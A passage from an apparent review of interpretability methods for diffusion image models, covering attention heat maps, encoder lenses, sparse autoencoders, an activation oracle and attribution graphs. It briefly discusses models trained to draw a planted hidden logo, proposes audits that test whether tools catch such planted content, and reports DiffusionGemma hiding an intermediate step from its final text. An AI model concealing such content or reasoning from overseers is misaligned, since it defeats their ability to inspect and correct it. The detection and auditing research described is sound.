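Even a clear finding may not identify who planted the logo. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by the first, and the second model drew the logo too. Its owner could trace the logo back to those pictures and find that whoever shared them knew nothing about it.

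### Faces and messages that are not there

People also find signals where there are none, such as faces in clouds or coffee stains, which is called pareidolia. *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024) collected 5,000 web images in which people had marked illusory faces, and ran a leading face detector on them. The faces it detected differed widely from the ones people had marked. Part of the difference may come from people's need to recognize animal faces as well as human ones.

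A pale shape in a generated window may look like a face to everyone who sees the picture, even if the model drew only a reflection. Software doesn't settle whether the shape is a face, because it makes different mistakes. In Jang and colleagues' study, the software often matched a yellow smiley logo to ordinary yellow circles until the researchers gave it more reference pictures.

Coincidences are even more likely with hidden messages, because there are so many ways to look for them. Someone might boost the contrast, examine one color at a time, or turn brightness values into letters. Suppose each method has a 0.1% chance of seeming to find a message in a picture that contains none. After 1,000 independent methods, the chance of at least one false find is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The claim that DALL-E 2 has a hidden vocabulary has the same problem, because the number of attempts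 behind it is unknown.

The remedy is to choose the decoder first. A decoder can be a program or a written question for human judges, as long as nobody changes it after seeing the results. The investigator then applies it to fresh pictures, which had no part in suggesting the idea, and to control pictures that cannot contain the signal. Gowal and colleagues describe a simple way to turn the controls into an error rate. If $k$ of $n$ control pictures score at least as high as the picture under test, then

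$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

If a picture without the signal comes from the same kind of source as the controls, it has at most a 5% chance of getting a $p$ of 0.05 or less. If none of 999 controls scores as high as the picture, $p$ is 0.001. With fewer controls, $p$ can't get that low.

The same approach works for a face that appears only occasionally. For the hypothetical lemon picture, the investigator could show judges many pictures and ask whether they see a face in the window, without telling them which prompt produced each picture. Suppose they see a face in 1% of several thousand control pictures made without the words "old photograph". If they see a face in 9 of 200 new pictures made with those words, coincidence is a poor explanation, because a 1% rate would produce nine or more only about once in 5,000 such tests. If they see a face in only 3 of the 200, pareidolia remains a good explanation.

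The error rate also has to be measured on enough pictures. In May 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial tools marketed as detectors of AI-generated pictures on 15 genuine images. One tool wrongly flagged six, a second flagged three, a third flagged one, and the other two made no mistakes. The first tool clearly has a problem, but a perfect score on 15 images is weak evidence of reliability, because a tool that wrongly flags 18% of genuine pictures would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

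## Reading what a diffusion model represents while it draws

A diffusion model runs its denoiser dozens of times to produce an image. If the model's weights are open, a researcher can record the activations from every run. Several tools turn these activations into something a person can read, such as a heat map, a picture, a list of features or an answer in English. The tools differ most in whether they can show content that the prompt never named, such as an unexpected face in a window.

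### Which word a region attends to

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, used the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion to draw one heat map for each word of a prompt. Each position in the picture draws most on the prompt tokens it matches best. If $q_i$ is the vector for position $i$ and $k_j$ the vector for token $j$, both of length $d$, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

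The attention weights of one token across all positions form a small map. The method, DAAM, enlarges these maps to the size of the picture and averages them over all attention heads and denoising steps. For the hypothetical picture of lemons on a kitchen table, the map for "lemons" should be brightest over the bowl.

Tang and colleagues checked how well the maps for nouns outlined the objects, and had people rate the maps for other kinds of words. The maps for descriptive adjectives were too broad, so a map for "old" might cover the whole kitchen. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) refines the averaging by scoring how strongly each attention head responds to a given visual concept and using the relevant heads for the map.

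Neither version helps much to explain a face that nobody asked for. The weights at each position add up to 1, so the positions that make up the face have to attend to something in the prompt. If all 77 tokens match about equally poorly, each gets roughly 1.3%, and a token with 3% will look like the cause. Much of the attention may also go to the padding tokens, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeat a summary of the whole prompt.

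Diffusion transformers add another difficulty because their word tokens change as the network runs. Yamamoto and colleagues describe an October 2026 study by Omer Dahary and others that found these tokens contain substantial information about the final picture even at early steps. A patch that attends to the token for "table" may therefore be picking up information about something other than a table.

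### Pictures from inside the text encoder

A second tool shows what the text encoder has made of the prompt at each of its layers. Normally, the output of the last layer goes through a final normalization and then to the denoiser. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, took the output $h^{l}$ of an earlier layer $l$ instead and generated a picture from that:

$$I_l = \text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}(h^{l})\big)$$

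Here $\text{ln}$ is the normalization and $\text{Diff}$ is the rest of the image generator. The method needs no extra training. Toker and colleagues applied it to every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd IF, using four seeds per prompt.

For the prompt "A cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, and the image from layer 20 showed clouds as frosting. Only the image from the final layer showed the cake on the cloud. Toker and colleagues compare the early layers to a "bag of concepts" that contains the objects but not the relations between them.

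The pictures are most informative when the final one is wrong. For prompts with one colored object or a simple relation, an earlier layer gave a correct picture in about 80% of the failures, so the encoder had represented the right content and then lost it. Other failures began earlier. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer, possibly because "black bear" is a common phrase.

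For the lemon picture, a researcher could generate a few hundred pictures from each layer of the encoder. If people appear much more often from some layer onward, the encoder probably turns "old photograph" into something close to "portrait". Many seeds are necessary because the denoiser adds details to these pictures too, so a single face could come from the denoiser.

A garbled picture from an early layer is hard to interpret. The layer may lack the concept, or the denoiser may be unable to use that layer's output because it learned to use only the last layer's. The lens also can't show anything that arises later, from the starting noise or within the denoiser.

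### Splitting activations into features

A tool has to read the denoiser to find content that no word in the prompt named. At each position in the image, a layer of the denoiser produces a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that the network represents far more concepts than the vector has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at once. The autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

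Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used the following version for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The input $x$ is the vector at one position. The encoder computes one number for each of several thousand features, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$ by adding the directions of the remaining features, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$.

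Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, $b$ is zero, and the autoencoder has learned three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. For $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, the three features score 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With $k = 1$, the autoencoder keeps the third and rebuilds the vector exactly, as $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8)$. If it had never learned the third direction, it would keep the second and return $(0, 1.6)$. A researcher would then see only the second feature, with no sign of the concept that was present.

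The features have no names, so Tinaz and colleagues labeled them. They generated 40,000 pictures, used software to outline and label the objects in them, and gave a feature an object's label if the feature was active in roughly the same area as the object. They then used the labeled features to predict where the things named by the nouns in 5,000 new prompts would appear.

The measure was intersection over union, the area that the predicted and actual regions share divided by the area they cover together. At the first denoising step, predictions from features in the middle block of the U-Net scored about 0.26. If the two regions were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap the other. The model's estimate of the finished picture showed no recognizable object at that point. To judge how good 0.26 is, one would want to compare it with the score of a guess that ignores the activations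 and puts each object in its most common place.

The prediction became more accurate until about the middle of the process and then leveled off. To test whether the features also affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues changed them at different stages. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and to change the style of whole pictures, for example to that of a cartoon.

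| Stage of denoising | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works | Changes the composition but not the style |
| Middle | Fails, with distortions | Works |
| Final | Fails | Changes only fine texture |

In one middle-stage attempt to move a large book to the top left, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in that corner turned into another book. Even early changes had to be strong to work. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the original information bypassed the changes through the U-Net's skip connections and through the prediction made without the prompt.

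Timing therefore matters in investigating the face in the window. Switching off a face feature late in the process could leave the face in place even if that feature had caused it earlier.

### Following a feature through time

Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each stage, so feature 300 in the early set has no particular connection with feature 300 in the middle set. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) instead built autoencoders that take account of the denoising step in diffusion transformers. They reported features at several levels, from three-dimensional structure to object classes, and used them to edit pictures and transfer styles.

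Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, wanted each feature to show when something entered the picture. This is difficult because activations carry over from step to step. Their solution is to predict each activation $a_i$ from the previous one with a linear formula, and keep only what the formula misses:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

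Suppose one activation takes the values 0, 0, 2, 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46 over six steps, and the formula predicts that each value will be 90% of the one before. The remainders are 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the change shows up only at the third step, where it happened. Yeung and colleagues train a single autoencoder on the first activation and all the later remainders together.

They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by switching the prompt during generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most gave the correct step in 60% of 1,160 cases, where guessing would give 25%. An autoencoder trained on the same sequences without the subtraction got 25%.

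On a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels instead of prompts, their method identified the correct step out of three 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an autoencoder modeled on TIDE. Both figures come from a classifier that used the five most informative features. When the researchers removed the size of the change and kept only its pattern, the two methods performed equally well.

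This approach can show when a change happened but can't explain it. Yeung and colleagues note that five features don't show what kind of edit took place, and that it is still unknown what the features mean or whether they cause anything.

### Searching thousands of features

An autoencoder with thousands of features is of little use unless someone can find the relevant ones. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search tool for diffusion transformers. For each feature, the tool takes the 64 image patches that activate that feature most strongly, embeds them with a network that places images and text in a shared space, and averages the results into one vector. A user can type "red dress" and get the feature whose patches fit best. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the query helps find a feature for the color instead of the garment.

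Xu and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in 1,000 test cases, only in the relevant region of the picture. These changes moved the region toward the requested description up to 86% as far as a comparison method that used the activations of a picture with the desired content. In one example, doubling the strength of a change nearly doubled the unwanted changes elsewhere without improving the result, so a feature with a clear meaning can still be a poor way to control the picture.

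They also trained 150 autoencoders that differed in type, layer and data preparation. Some reconstructed the activations very accurately even though many of their features were hardly ever active. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has a feature for everything that matters.

The search also leaves out any feature that is active in fewer than 64 of the collected pictures. If a feature responds to something that appears in one picture in 10,000, a researcher would have to generate about 640,000 pictures to make it searchable. The tool can also return such a feature only if someone thinks to type "sad woman".

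DreamReader, the toolkit from Prakash and colleagues, lets researchers find influential components, steer a model, translate activations between models and train autoencoders with the same software. It records the model version, seeds and settings of every run so that others can repeat an experiment, whereas nobody can repeat the process that made Swanson's Loab pictures. In one demonstration, Prakash and colleagues took the direction for "sad" from a customized version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, translated it for the original model, and used it to change a picture of a child. The demonstrations cover only a few prompts, so they show that the software works but not how reliable the methods are.

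### Asking a language model what is coming

All of these tools require the researcher to choose a word, a layer or a feature. Yamamoto and colleagues instead trained a language model to answer ordinary questions about a picture the image model has not finished. They call it the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle ("the oracle" below).

Its input comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which divides a picture into 1,024 patches and represents each as a vector of 1,536 numbers. A small convolutional network condenses these into 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of a question such as "What color is the hat?" Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, then writes the answer.

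For training, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one picture from each of 500,000 prompts and saved the activations from three layers at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used each prompt and finished picture to write five questions with answers, two about things the prompt stated and three about details it left open. The researchers discarded many questions that the language model could answer without seeing the prompt or picture, leaving about 2.5 million pairs of questions and answers. They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps, and each oracle took about nine days to train on one graphics processor.

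The test used 1,000 new prompts and 3,000 questions of each kind. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did not help write the training questions.

| What answered the questions | Details in the prompt | Details absent from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle without activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle with activations from other pictures | 22.2 | 37.5 |
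| Image reader | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle | 55.3 | 66.6 |

Without activations (first row), the oracle correctly guessed more than a third of the unstated details, because many have a usual answer. Activations from the correct picture added about 31 points, while activations from other pictures added almost nothing, so the oracle does get information from the activations it receives.

The image reader, a language model that accepts images, received the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture at step 6, which is often still blurry. The image reader's lower score suggests that the activations contain details not yet visible in that estimate. But the comparison favors the oracle, which, unlike the image reader, was trained on millions of similar questions. Training an image reader on the same questions and the blurred pictures would make the comparison fairer.

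The oracle's accuracy on unstated details generally rose at later steps. Its accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, so it could already read them early. Accuracy on textures, clothing and colors improved much more. This fits what Tinaz and colleagues found with a different method and model. Still, a wrong answer at step 6 can mean either that the activations lack the detail or that the oracle can't extract it.

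### Would it find a face in the window?

The oracle is the most direct tool so far for finding content nobody requested, because a user can ask "What is visible in the background?" without mentioning a face. The user can also ask this at step 6, before most of the picture has formed. But the published test leaves three doubts about how well this would work.

Each test prompt had only one picture, so the oracle could have recognized the prompt from the activations and answered with what the model usually draws for it. Yamamoto and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the prompt to a language model, and the prompt with the blurred picture to the image reader. Both did worse than the oracle on unstated details, but neither had learned what this image model usually draws. That knowledge would not help the oracle detect the face if it appears with only three seeds in a hundred. A better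 test would run each prompt with many seeds and check whether the oracle's answers change when the pictures do.

The oracle may also report things that aren't there, because only 3% of the training pictures came with a question about something absent. Suppose it detects 90% of faces in windows and falsely reports a face in 10% of the runs without one. If 30 of 1,000 runs had such a face, it would report 27 of them along with 97 that don't exist, so only about one report in five would be right.

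The third doubt is whether the oracle can recognize disturbing pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues removed prompts from several sources when a score or keyword marked them as not safe for work, so the oracle may have seen few violent scenes in training. Its average accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would recognize such a scene.

### From what is coming to why

If the oracle correctly reports a woman's face at step 6, the investigator learns that the activations already point to a face and that the later steps didn't introduce it. The investigator still doesn't know whether the face came from the words "old photograph", a memorized portrait or the starting noise.

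Asking the oracle why the face is there wouldn't help. A language model wrote the oracle's training answers using only the prompt and the finished picture, so they contained no information about causes inside the denoiser. The oracle might still give a fluent reply, but it would be no better as evidence than ChatGPT's statement that it had hallucinated a scene.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested the oracle by steering the image model. They trained a small set of added parameters in the model to change the oracle's answer at step 6, for instance from "Photography" to "Pencil". If the oracle relied on patterns that the denoiser doesn't use, this could change the oracle's answer without changing the picture. They tried eight attributes, including rain and a watercolor style, on 32 prompts each. The table shows how often each attribute appeared, with a limit on how much the pictures could differ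 visually from the originals.

| Method | Small change allowed | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the image reader | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| Concept Sliders, an earlier method | 17% | 57% | 76% |
| Training against the oracle | 41% | 68% | 81% |

The pictures changed in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the oracle reads something the denoiser uses. The rates are probably somewhat too high for all three methods, because the researchers chose the best steering strength on the same 32 prompts. A language model judged the results.

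The oracle can also help to narrow down where an attribute comes from. The scores used for the swaps between red and blue doors came from tracing its answers back to components of the denoiser. Yamamoto and colleagues also trained changes to only eight components at a time. Changes to the eight with the highest scores for an attribute produced it in 34% of pictures, compared with 17% for the top eight of an unrelated attribute and 8% for eight random ones. The scores identify influential components but not the order in which they act on each other, which transcoders and attribution graphs try to show.

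### Readable states in DiffusionGemma

A model can have readable intermediate states and still be hard to explain. DiffusionGemma, a text model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block at every denoising step. It passes the current tokens to the next step, along with a vector for each position that summarizes which other tokens are likely.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of transparency: whether people can understand snapshots of the computation, and whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

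The snapshots between steps were fairly readable. When the researchers replaced each vector with one that kept only tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well on their tests as before. Even at the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at that position or nearby. This matters because treating the vectors as readable cuts the longest chain of computation without a readable state from 28.6 times to 1.1 times the length in the comparable Gemma 4 model.

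Reading DiffusionGemma's intermediate layers was harder. Engels and colleagues tried the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of a network into the words that the final layer would produce from it. (It inspired Diffusion Lens, which produces pictures instead.) They struggled to get the logit lens working well and list the reason as an open question.

The difficulty may lie with that tool. *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, a follow-up study, found that several other methods fitted to Gemma 4, including a related lens, largely worked on DiffusionGemma too. But DiffusionGemma is an adapted version of Gemma 4, and according to the study, the findings may not apply to diffusion models in general. For an image denoiser trained from scratch, there is no earlier model whose tools researchers could reuse.

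An example from Engels and colleagues shows why the order of events matters. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. Often the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished text did not show a digit the model had needed to get the rest right.

If something similar happened in an image model, an early face might affect the composition of the kitchen and then turn into a reflection. The oracle would be poor at noticing this because its training answers describe the finished picture, so reporting a face that later disappeared would have counted as a mistake.

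### Features that are missing or unused

Rare content is the hardest to find with a learned set of features. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 layer that Yeung and colleagues studied has 64 positions. If an odd face covers two of them and appears in 3% of pictures, it accounts for about one in a thousand of the autoencoder's training vectors. Ignoring those vectors barely affects the training score, so the autoencoder may never learn a feature for the face.

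Yeung and colleagues' autoencoder explained 47% of the variation in the original activations, and the version without subtraction explained 58%. The unexplained variation may not be important, but it could easily contain the cause of an unusual picture. The oracle has no list of features, but it also tends to miss anything that its training questions rarely mentioned.

The opposite problem occurs when people can read a feature but the model no longer uses it for the purpose they have in mind. In the final stage that Tinaz and colleagues studied, for example, the features showed very accurately where each object was, but changing them didn't move anything. A researcher who decided when to intervene by accuracy alone would have chosen the worst stage for moving objects.

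Researchers could use models with planted content to measure how often these tools miss something. They could take a version of SDXL that draws a hidden logo, like those of Jang and colleagues, and give it to a team that knows only that something is wrong. The team would train an autoencoder or an oracle and report anything suspicious. The researchers could repeat this with logos that appear in 40%, 4% and 0.4% of pictures, and with untouched models as controls, to measure how rare unwanted content has to be before the tools stop finding it.

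## Tracing the chain of causes inside a diffusion transformer

Given the prompt "a white stop sign on the road", FLUX.1 usually draws a red one. An explanation has to show what activated the feature for red, and what activated those causes in turn. Finding a feature that is active on red regions isn't enough, since it would be active on any red sign. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces such chains of causes in FLUX.1 with circuit tracing, a method first developed for language models.

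### Following a feature through a nonlinear layer

Each transformer block contains attention and an MLP, which handles one token at a time. Both add their results to a running vector for each token. If the attention weights are known, attention only multiplies and adds, so it is easy to follow a feature through it. Following a feature through the MLP is harder because the MLP's neurons respond nonlinearly.

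A sparse autoencoder can't provide a fixed link from a feature before the MLP to a feature after it. It only rebuilds the activations at one point in the network, and a feature's effect through the MLP can depend on which other features are active. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs and outputs only the amount above 1. If a stop sign feature and a road feature each supply 1, the neuron outputs 1. Switching off the stop sign feature reduces the output to 0, which suggests a strong link. But in a picture without a road, the neuron outputs 0 whether or not the stop sign feature is active. Each sparse autoencoder feature typically involves a great many such neurons.

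Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use Polish surnames to illustrate the problem. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for these names activates a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes has no effect on it. Averaging over many sentences shows the general tendency but not what happened in a particular sentence.

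Their solution is a transcoder, a wide network that receives the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The formula resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but $\hat{y}$ has to match what comes out of the MLP rather than what went in. Training also penalizes activity, so only a few features are active at once. The only nonlinear part is the ReLU, which sets each feature's activation. An active feature $i$ then always adds the same direction $d_i$, multiplied by its activation $z_i$. A later feature $j$ responds to its own direction $e_j$. If no attention lies between them, the contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

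$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The part in parentheses is the same for every input. With $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $e_j = (1, 0.5)$, it equals 1, so an activation of 3 adds 3 to feature $j$. For another later feature with direction $(0.5, -1)$, it equals −0.5, so the same activation subtracts 1.5 from that feature.

Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features of each kind from a language model without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

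*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version of transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how earlier features, inputs and unexplained remainders add up to later features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the approach to a model that takes images as input, and Mazur and colleagues applied it to a model that generates images.

### Building an attribution graph

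Mazur and colleagues ran most of their experiments on FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version that needs only four denoising steps. Of its 57 blocks, the first 19 keep the prompt's tokens and the image patches in separate streams, each with its own MLPs, and the streams interact only through attention. The other 38 blocks process everything together. The researchers trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total, with 49,152 features each. Each transcoder also receives the current denoising step, because activations change greatly from step to step.

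When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, the generated pictures kept their overall composition but differed in textures and small objects. Errors accumulate over blocks and steps, so they build each graph from a corrected copy of the model that is valid for only one prompt, seed and step:

1. Choose a target, which is one feature in one block, at one position and one denoising step. For the stop sign, this could be the feature for red at a patch on the sign.
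2. Run the original model and record its activations.
3. Freeze attention, so that every token draws on the others exactly as it did in that run. Freeze the scaling factors in the normalization layers too.
4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the recorded difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's.

The corrected copy gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding. With the set of active features held fixed, everything between them is now multiplication and addition. The target's value before its ReLU is therefore a plain sum:

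$$h = b + \sum_s A_s$$

Here $b$ collects the constants, and each $A_s$ is the contribution of one source. A source can be an earlier feature, an input (a prompt token or a noisy patch) or an error term for what a transcoder missed. Up to a fixed scaling factor, a feature with activation $z_s$ and direction $d_s$ contributes $A_s = z_s\,(g_s \cdot d_s)$, where $g_s$ measures how strongly $h$ responds to a change at the point where the feature adds its output. A single backward pass from the target computes $g_s$ for every source.

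Suppose, for illustration, that $b$ is −3, the features on the words "stop sign" contribute 6, those for "white" contribute −2, and inputs and errors contribute 1.5. Then $h$ is 2.5 and the feature for red is active. Without the "stop sign" features, $h$ would be −3.5 and the feature for red would be inactive.

This first pass shows what activated the target but not what activated the sources, so the program repeats the backward pass with the sources as targets. Because doing this for every feature would take far too long, the program traces the 50 most influential features at a time and stops after 1,000 passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The program puts the features it never traced into additional error terms.

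Finally, the program merges copies of the same feature at different positions and prunes the graph. Within each stream, it keeps the features and inputs that carry 80% of the influence on the target, then the connections that carry 98% of what remains. For image features, this reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 points to 310, with about 16,000 connections between them. A person still has to group similar features and work out what the graph means.

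The arithmetic is exact for the corrected copy, but the original model could respond differently to a change. To check this, Mazur and colleagues removed single features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. The rank correlation with the graph's predictions averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.72 for a similar test on a language model. The graphs are a fairly good guide to which links matter, but a particular link can be wrong.

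### Why the stop sign comes out red

In the graph for the white stop sign, features on the words "stop sign", which respond to objects that are usually red, push the red feature up. Features for "white" push it down, but less strongly.

To test this, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activations of selected features by −80 during generation. They call this suppression, but it is much stronger than switching a feature off, because it reverses the feature's contribution and makes it 80 times as large. They tried it on the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. Suppressing only the red feature gave the requested color in a minority of pictures. Also suppressing three of the text features that increase the red feature's activation gave the requested color in 26 to 30 of the 30 pictures, depending on the prompt.

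Changing four features might work better than changing one, regardless of which features are chosen. So a second experiment compared several ways of choosing the three features to change along with the red one, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each. An annotator judged every picture without knowing how it had been made.

| Features suppressed | Requested color | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
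| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| With the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| With the three that stand out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| With the three most often active together with red | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The companion features chosen from the graph worked much better than the red feature alone. But features chosen because they are often active together with red, which requires no graph, worked nearly as well, and the 5.4-point difference is not statistically significant. Three of the eight prompts were also ones where the graph's companions had already worked.

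Suppressing the graph's companion features destroyed fewer objects, 13.8% against 21.7%, but this gap shrank to 2.5 points and was not significant when a vision-language model judged the same pictures. The prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate" lost its object in all 30 pictures, which make up most of the roughly 33 losses behind the 13.8% figure. A strawberry may hardly be recognizable without red, so the figure depends heavily on which eight objects the researchers chose.

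The evidence for the graphs is stronger on two other models. On FLUX.1 dev, a slower version with 50 steps, the graph's companions produced the requested color in 81.9% of the pictures that had been red before, compared with 62.7% for the companions that are often active together with red. The graph's companions also destroyed fewer objects, 7.2% compared with 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's companions produced the requested color in 65.7% of the pictures, compared with 41.4% for the others, but they still destroyed a third of the objects. Only the vision-language model judged these pictures, and it was more lenient than the human annotator about partly recolored objects. Since it judged both methods, leniency alone probably doesn't explain such large differences.

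### Features that a search by keyword would miss

Attribution graphs can also reveal features that contribute to an object but aren't active on its name. For "a baseball bat on a table", the graph contained features that respond to words such as "batter" and "glove". In 87.5% of 48 pictures, suppressing these features left an object of the same shape, often a plain stick, that annotators no longer recognized as a baseball bat. Suppressing features active on "baseball bat" itself did this in 27.1%. The vision-language model classified many of the sticks as clear bats, so its figure for the first intervention was only 37.5%.

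This matters for unrequested content because the words that lead to it may not name it. In the hypothetical picture of lemons on a kitchen table with a face in the window, the words "old photograph" could lead to the face without mentioning one. A researcher who searched for features active on the word "face" would find nothing in that prompt.

Some features suppress other content. Mazur and colleagues found one that is active on the word "dog" and weakens cat features. Reversing it turned a dog into a cat in none of 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat in 13, though the combined test used weaker settings than the separate ones, so it isn't a clean comparison.

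A face in a window could similarly appear because a feature that normally prevents it was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such causes are easy to miss because their graphs normally include only active features. They recommend comparing an input where the feature is active with one where it isn't.

### Early causes and late causes

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at each of the four denoising steps. At the first step, sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the attribution. By the last step, they accounted for 5.4%, and sources in the image stream accounted for the rest.

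An intervention confirmed that timing matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of 36 pictures, but doing so during the last two steps removed it from none. Similarly, Tinaz and colleagues found that, in an older model, objects could be moved only early in the process.

The change was nearly the same on FLUX.1 dev. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text stream still accounted for about 36% of the attribution at the last noise level tested, so how early someone has to intervene probably depends on the model.

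By the last step, the image patches already contain what the prompt contributed at earlier steps. A graph of the last step starts from those patches, so it would attribute a cat's eye mostly to the patches showing the rest of the cat. The small text share at that step therefore doesn't mean that the prompt had little influence on the finished picture.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole picture, and even that explanation is incomplete. For image targets, earlier features account for an average of 46% of the quantity being explained ($h - b$). Error terms account for 30% and inputs for 12%, and the rest is lost when the program drops small contributions and prunes the graph. For text targets, features account for 84%. The graphs are therefore less complete for image targets, which matter most for explaining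 how the visual content of a strange picture forms.

Another gap is that the method freezes attention, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a language model reads about "Aunt Sally" and later completes the word "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to draw on that word.

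Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap for language models. How strongly one token draws on another depends on a score, which they split into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(u_i^\top W v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the token that receives information, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the token that supplies it, and $W$ belongs to the attention head. In a picture, a pair might consist of a feature for window panes and a feature for photographs. If 200 features are active at the patch and 50 at the word, there are 10,000 pairs for each head. The method also doesn't automatically show why the head attended less to other tokens. The version that Kamath and colleagues adopted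 uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the links through MLPs again depend on the input.

Mazur and colleagues also left out the last 3 separate-stream blocks and all 38 blocks that process text and image together, 41 of the 57 blocks in total. Including the 38 would have required a transcoder for each, which exceeded the researchers' computing budget. A target feature affects the finished picture only through the omitted blocks. The researchers can see this effect by changing the feature and looking at the result, but the graph doesn't explain how the feature produces it.

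Some models apply guidance by running the denoiser both with and without the prompt. For these models, a graph covers only the run with the prompt. This would be a serious gap in explaining a picture like Loab if the negative weight used to make it acted on the difference between the two predictions.

Even tracing a cause to the text stream may not identify the word responsible. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that a prompt's meaning does not simply stay on the tokens that encode it. Mazur and colleagues likewise found that most of the text features they examined in a late block were no longer tied to particular words, and many were active only on the marker that ends the prompt. If a graph leads to that marker, a researcher has to follow the chain further back to find the word.

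The researchers also describe two failures. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 schnell left out the cat in only 7 of 80 pictures. Features for emptiness in the text stream were active on "without", but amplifying them raised the number only to 10. Directly suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80. For a bicycle with square wheels, features for roundness weakened, as the prompt required, but the wheels stayed round.

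Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the instruction correctly but that this information doesn't reach the image stream. Another possibility is that the emptiness features respond to words such as "empty" and "without" but play no part in determining which objects appear. In either case, the graph includes features that look relevant but have almost no effect.

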